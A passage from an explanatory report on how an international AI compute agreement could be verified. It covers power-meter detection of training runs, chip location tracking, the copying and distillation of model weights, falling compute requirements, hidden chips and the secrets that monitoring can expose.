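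Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The verifier would rerun samples of the declared work on trusted chips to check that the declarations were true, then use the sensors to check that the declared jobs accounted for all the computation the data centre had done. If the power readings indicated 100 units of computation and the declared jobs accounted for only 70, the operator would have to explain the other 30. Power meters are common, but nobody has yet built a complete verification system that could withstand an operator determined to cheat.

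The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. These need little or no new technology, so governments could use them soon. Insiders supplied much of the decisive evidence in Iraq and the Soviet Union. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of these layers as unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

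Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, and they conclude that states could eventually have confidence in all six layers. They expect that, for now, a state could get around the layers that rely on chips and devices. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### What a power meter can detect

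Researchers have begun to test one of the unbuilt parts, detecting AI training from power use. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for this method. That October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported some from simulations.

In a typical large training run, the chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When a data centre answers users' requests instead, its power use fluctuates irregularly. The rhythm of training drifts as individual chips slow down or overheat, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a drifting signal.

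Researchers simulated five-minute recordings of power use at a data centre whose operator had declared that it was mainly answering requests. In half of the simulations, it was secretly training a model instead. They set the alarm to go off for 1% of the innocent recordings. It then caught at least 96% of the training runs if the operator was not trying to hide them. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% after moderate drift. A fairly basic meter is enough, since it only has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

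If each five-minute check has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest operator would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings into a single test for the whole run, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work.

Only one of the eight methods tested for disguising a run hid a large share of the readings. Its most effective form hid 73% of the five-minute periods, yet the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In an experiment with a small language model, this form also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%, and another form increased it by 267%. If the lower figure held for the largest models, the 90-day run on 32,000 chips would need about 62,000 chips to finish on time, or almost six months on the original chips.

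That condition is far from certain, because the experimental model had only 30 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. The power readings were also synthetic. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they devised their own model of ordinary requests and have not checked it against a real data centre. Nearly all the runs that were still undetected after a day would have escaped this test however long it continued. The method also works only on training with a regular rhythm within the range searched.

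The meter also detects training only indirectly, by its rhythm, so some innocent work with a similar rhythm could set it off. It does not show how large a run is, so it would be most useful at a site that had promised to do no training at all. If an agreement allowed small runs and banned large ones, verifiers would need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Location checks and American law

The hardware measure closest to becoming law would check the location of chips rather than their use. The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it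 to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

The draft allows for inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signals can reveal location because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message from a server at a known location within a thousandth of a second, it cannot be more than 150 km from that server. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

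Nvidia has since taken some steps of its own towards tracking chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company said on 30 November it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about half a percent of Epoch's worldwide count.

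The company gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to show that a chip meant for Malaysia was in Beijing, but not to identify the building an inspector should visit.

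An international agreement could build on this technology but would have to change who controls it. Fleet Intelligence lets an American company track its products and help the US government with audits. China would have little reason to trust the results unless its experts could examine the software, and the United States would want the same access to any system that tracked Chinese chips.

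## What makes AI compute harder to check

Chip registers, satellites and power meters can help a verifier detect a large training run while it is happening. They are much less useful once the run has finished, because its product is a file that anyone with access can copy.

### Copying the weights

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit a second can copy it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, although training the model may have taken thousands of chips several months.

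Models of this size are already public. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Even if each chip did three times as much useful work as those in the 32,000-chip example, the run would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of a 10²⁶ threshold, so an agreement with that threshold would not have covered it. A later agreement could stop companies from releasing more models, but it could not recall copies people have already downloaded.

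Weights can also leak against the owner's wishes. Meta shared the first version of LLaMA only with approved researchers, but it appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after its announcement. Public examples of outright theft are harder to find, but that is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

A rival can get much of a model's ability without the file by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This can take far less computation than starting from scratch. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had found signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, and in February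 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its own. That October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move reasoning traces (the working a model produces before it answers) between models. This could make distillation even cheaper.

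Biology has a slower version of this problem, since a laboratory can regrow a pathogen from a small sample. But an ordinary fermenter can turn that sample into a stockpile, whereas a copied model needs chips to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the trillion-parameter file takes 13 of them. That few chips can answer many requests at once, and might be all that a team of hackers or weapons designers needs. But running millions of AI workers would take large data centres, which a verifier has some chance of finding.

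Because models are easy to copy, the verifier also has little time. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who compares AI verification with nuclear arms control, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that detecting a banned run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The verifier would have at most 90 days to notice the 32,000-chip run, confirm the suspicion and get the run stopped, whereas UN inspectors argued with Iraq about Al Hakam for four years.

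### The same model from fewer chips

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the computation needed for any given capability keeps falling. A training run that needs 32,000 chips today will need fewer next year, and will eventually fit in a building that satellites cannot identify.

Nobody knows how fast this is happening. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the necessary computation halved about every eight months. More recent estimates are mostly faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests, and concluded that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their range ran from no improvement at all to 50-fold. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance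 that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60-fold figure from a weighted average of trends at different capability levels. The median from the same study is 16-fold, by Epoch AI's account. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

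The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the 32,000-chip run, assuming that it still has to finish in 90 days on the same type of chip:

| Source | Compute needed for the same capability | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Halves every 8 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Falls 6-fold a year | 8 months | 23 months |
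| Epoch AI | Falls 10-fold a year | 6 months | 18 months |
| MIRI | Falls 60-fold a year | 3 months | 10 months |

The agreement among the first three is less reassuring because one researcher, Anson Ho, worked on all of them. They also assume that efficiency gains are equally large for small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, to measure how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They then trained transformers and the older type of model that transformers replaced at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from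 about sixfold in the smallest runs to 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the computation that developers were using by 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help large runs most.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers got much of their apparent progress in algorithms by using more computation, so a cap on computation would slow that progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with computation fixed at a low level, the halving time would have been about 13 months instead of seven. At that rate, it would take 22 months before the 32,000-chip run could fit on 10,000 chips and more than five years before it could fit on 1,000.

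Designing an agreement around the slower figure would be risky. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the conclusion about 2023 depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better data or post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their own runs kept getting larger. Under a lasting cap, they might look for methods that favour small runs.

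There is better evidence that a compute threshold is likely to delay capabilities nobody has yet reached more effectively than it prevents the spread of existing ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of performance among the best models of each period. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest test score fell 50-fold over the same period.

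### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first task to become unmanageable. Monitoring works chip by chip, so it can continue however low that amount falls, though at greater cost. Tracking chips from the factory also works for small numbers, though a few chips are easier to divert in transit than thousands. Searching, by contrast, gets harder as sites get smaller. The 2023 estimate of no more than 1,325 data centres above 10 MW also put the number above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 chips, at between 10,000 and 30,000. An unlabelled 0.1 MW site would use about as much electricity as any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

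Secret chip factories would also become more practical, because a cheat would need fewer and simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect such a factory to be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

One reply is that governments can lower the threshold as efficiency improves, provided that they register the chips early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that works this way. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²², and the parties could change both limits. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site. A small council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement so that it could react quickly. BWC members, who need consensus,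 have failed for decades to agree on much smaller changes.

Early registration would remove most of the need to search small buildings later. It would not help with chips already missing when registration began, which Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate could number about a million. Those chips would age, and their owner could not replace them if tracking worked, so this problem should shrink over time, unlike the problem of a hidden pathogen collection.

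The low limits would extend monitoring to universities and fairly small companies, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s could also hold a full copy of the trillion-parameter model, so even this rule would not stop somebody from running one in secret.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to judge what a researcher was trying to achieve, which is the main difficulty with the BWC, and they could not do this by counting chips. Forethought points out that the case for such restrictions is weaker if efficiency gains depend on scale, since a cap on training runs would then stay effective for longer without them.

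### Chips and computation outside the count

The best-known gap in the existing controls is smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for four of the 32,000-chip runs at once. But these figures are a poor guide to how well an international agreement would work, because the smugglers were evading American export controls that China had no wish to enforce. If China joined an agreement, it would have to declare smuggled chips too, though other members might find it hard to tell whether it had declared them all.

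China also makes its own AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Foreign governments know about the factories, so the difficulty is getting inspectors inside. Gaming cards and ordinary processors would be harder to track because there are so many. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis but expect hardware progress to make them more useful for training.

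Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Companies with fast private networks already do this, and Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres in 2023. Training runs over the public internet have been much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

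An agreement would therefore have to limit the whole run rather than each site. Daley describes this as a problem of accounting and attribution, because the sites may belong to different companies in different countries. Verifiers would need records from every site to notice that the sites were part of the same run.

A threshold that counts only the compute used in the main training run misses any capability a model gains afterward. Three more weeks of training raised Mistral's Large 4 from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks. Reasoning models also do better when they use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI reports that on some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models improved results by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

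Using a model also takes less computation each year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined four estimates, giving the most weight to one of the computation needed to use models, and estimated that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 chips could do as much work after two years as 6,250 can today. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes about a threefold improvement a year to algorithms. Tadepalli warns that the available estimates differ by a factor of ten.

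Counting chips would still be useful, because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, as well as total training compute. These speed limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 chips of the kind in the 32,000-chip example. A verifier could apply a speed limit without working out whether the chips were training a model or running one.

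### What monitoring gives away

Verifiers could close many of these gaps if they could see more of what happens in data centres, but states have good reasons to refuse. The same cluster of chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces.

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, which sites are used for national security work, and how a leading company trains its models. Vaynman and Volpe associate this disclosure problem with highly integrated technologies, and limiting the inspection to chips does not remove it.

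Daley argues that better monitoring technology can also make verification harder, even though a sensor collects less information than an inspector walking around the building. Software that can detect a banned training run can also extract more from harmless data. A series of brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The monitoring state can also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI. The inspected state expects this and hands over less. The monitoring state is then less sure that its rival is complying, so it asks for more.

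Domestic politics can keep this cycle going. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. No technical measurement could show how many were enough, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every possible evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. Meeting their demands would require more access, which would expose more secrets.

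Daley argues from history and reasoning and does not measure how much any particular check would reveal. Some checks on AI compute might reveal very little. A biological inspector has to enter the plant and will remember how its equipment is laid out, but the trusted computer that Baker and colleagues propose for data centres could report only whether the operator had kept the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an operator could in principle use one to prove that a training run had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

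Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a check reveals and wants agreements to require them. Recent research has reduced the leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a complete system could withstand a hostile state. A proof about declared chips does not help to find undeclared ones. Methods that do help, such as intelligence work and interviews, have no comparable protection against leakage.

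States could instead move their military work into separate data centres and keep inspectors out of them. Mahley's objection to exempting biodefence laboratories would then apply, since a state that wanted to cheat would use the exempt sites. Exempting sites would be less dangerous for AI, though, because the parties could limit how many chips went into them.

Daley recommends that experts from both sides start testing verification methods together before their governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban. Their work took two decades, but if Epoch AI's best guess is right, the 32,000-chip run would need only 1,000 chips within a year and a half.
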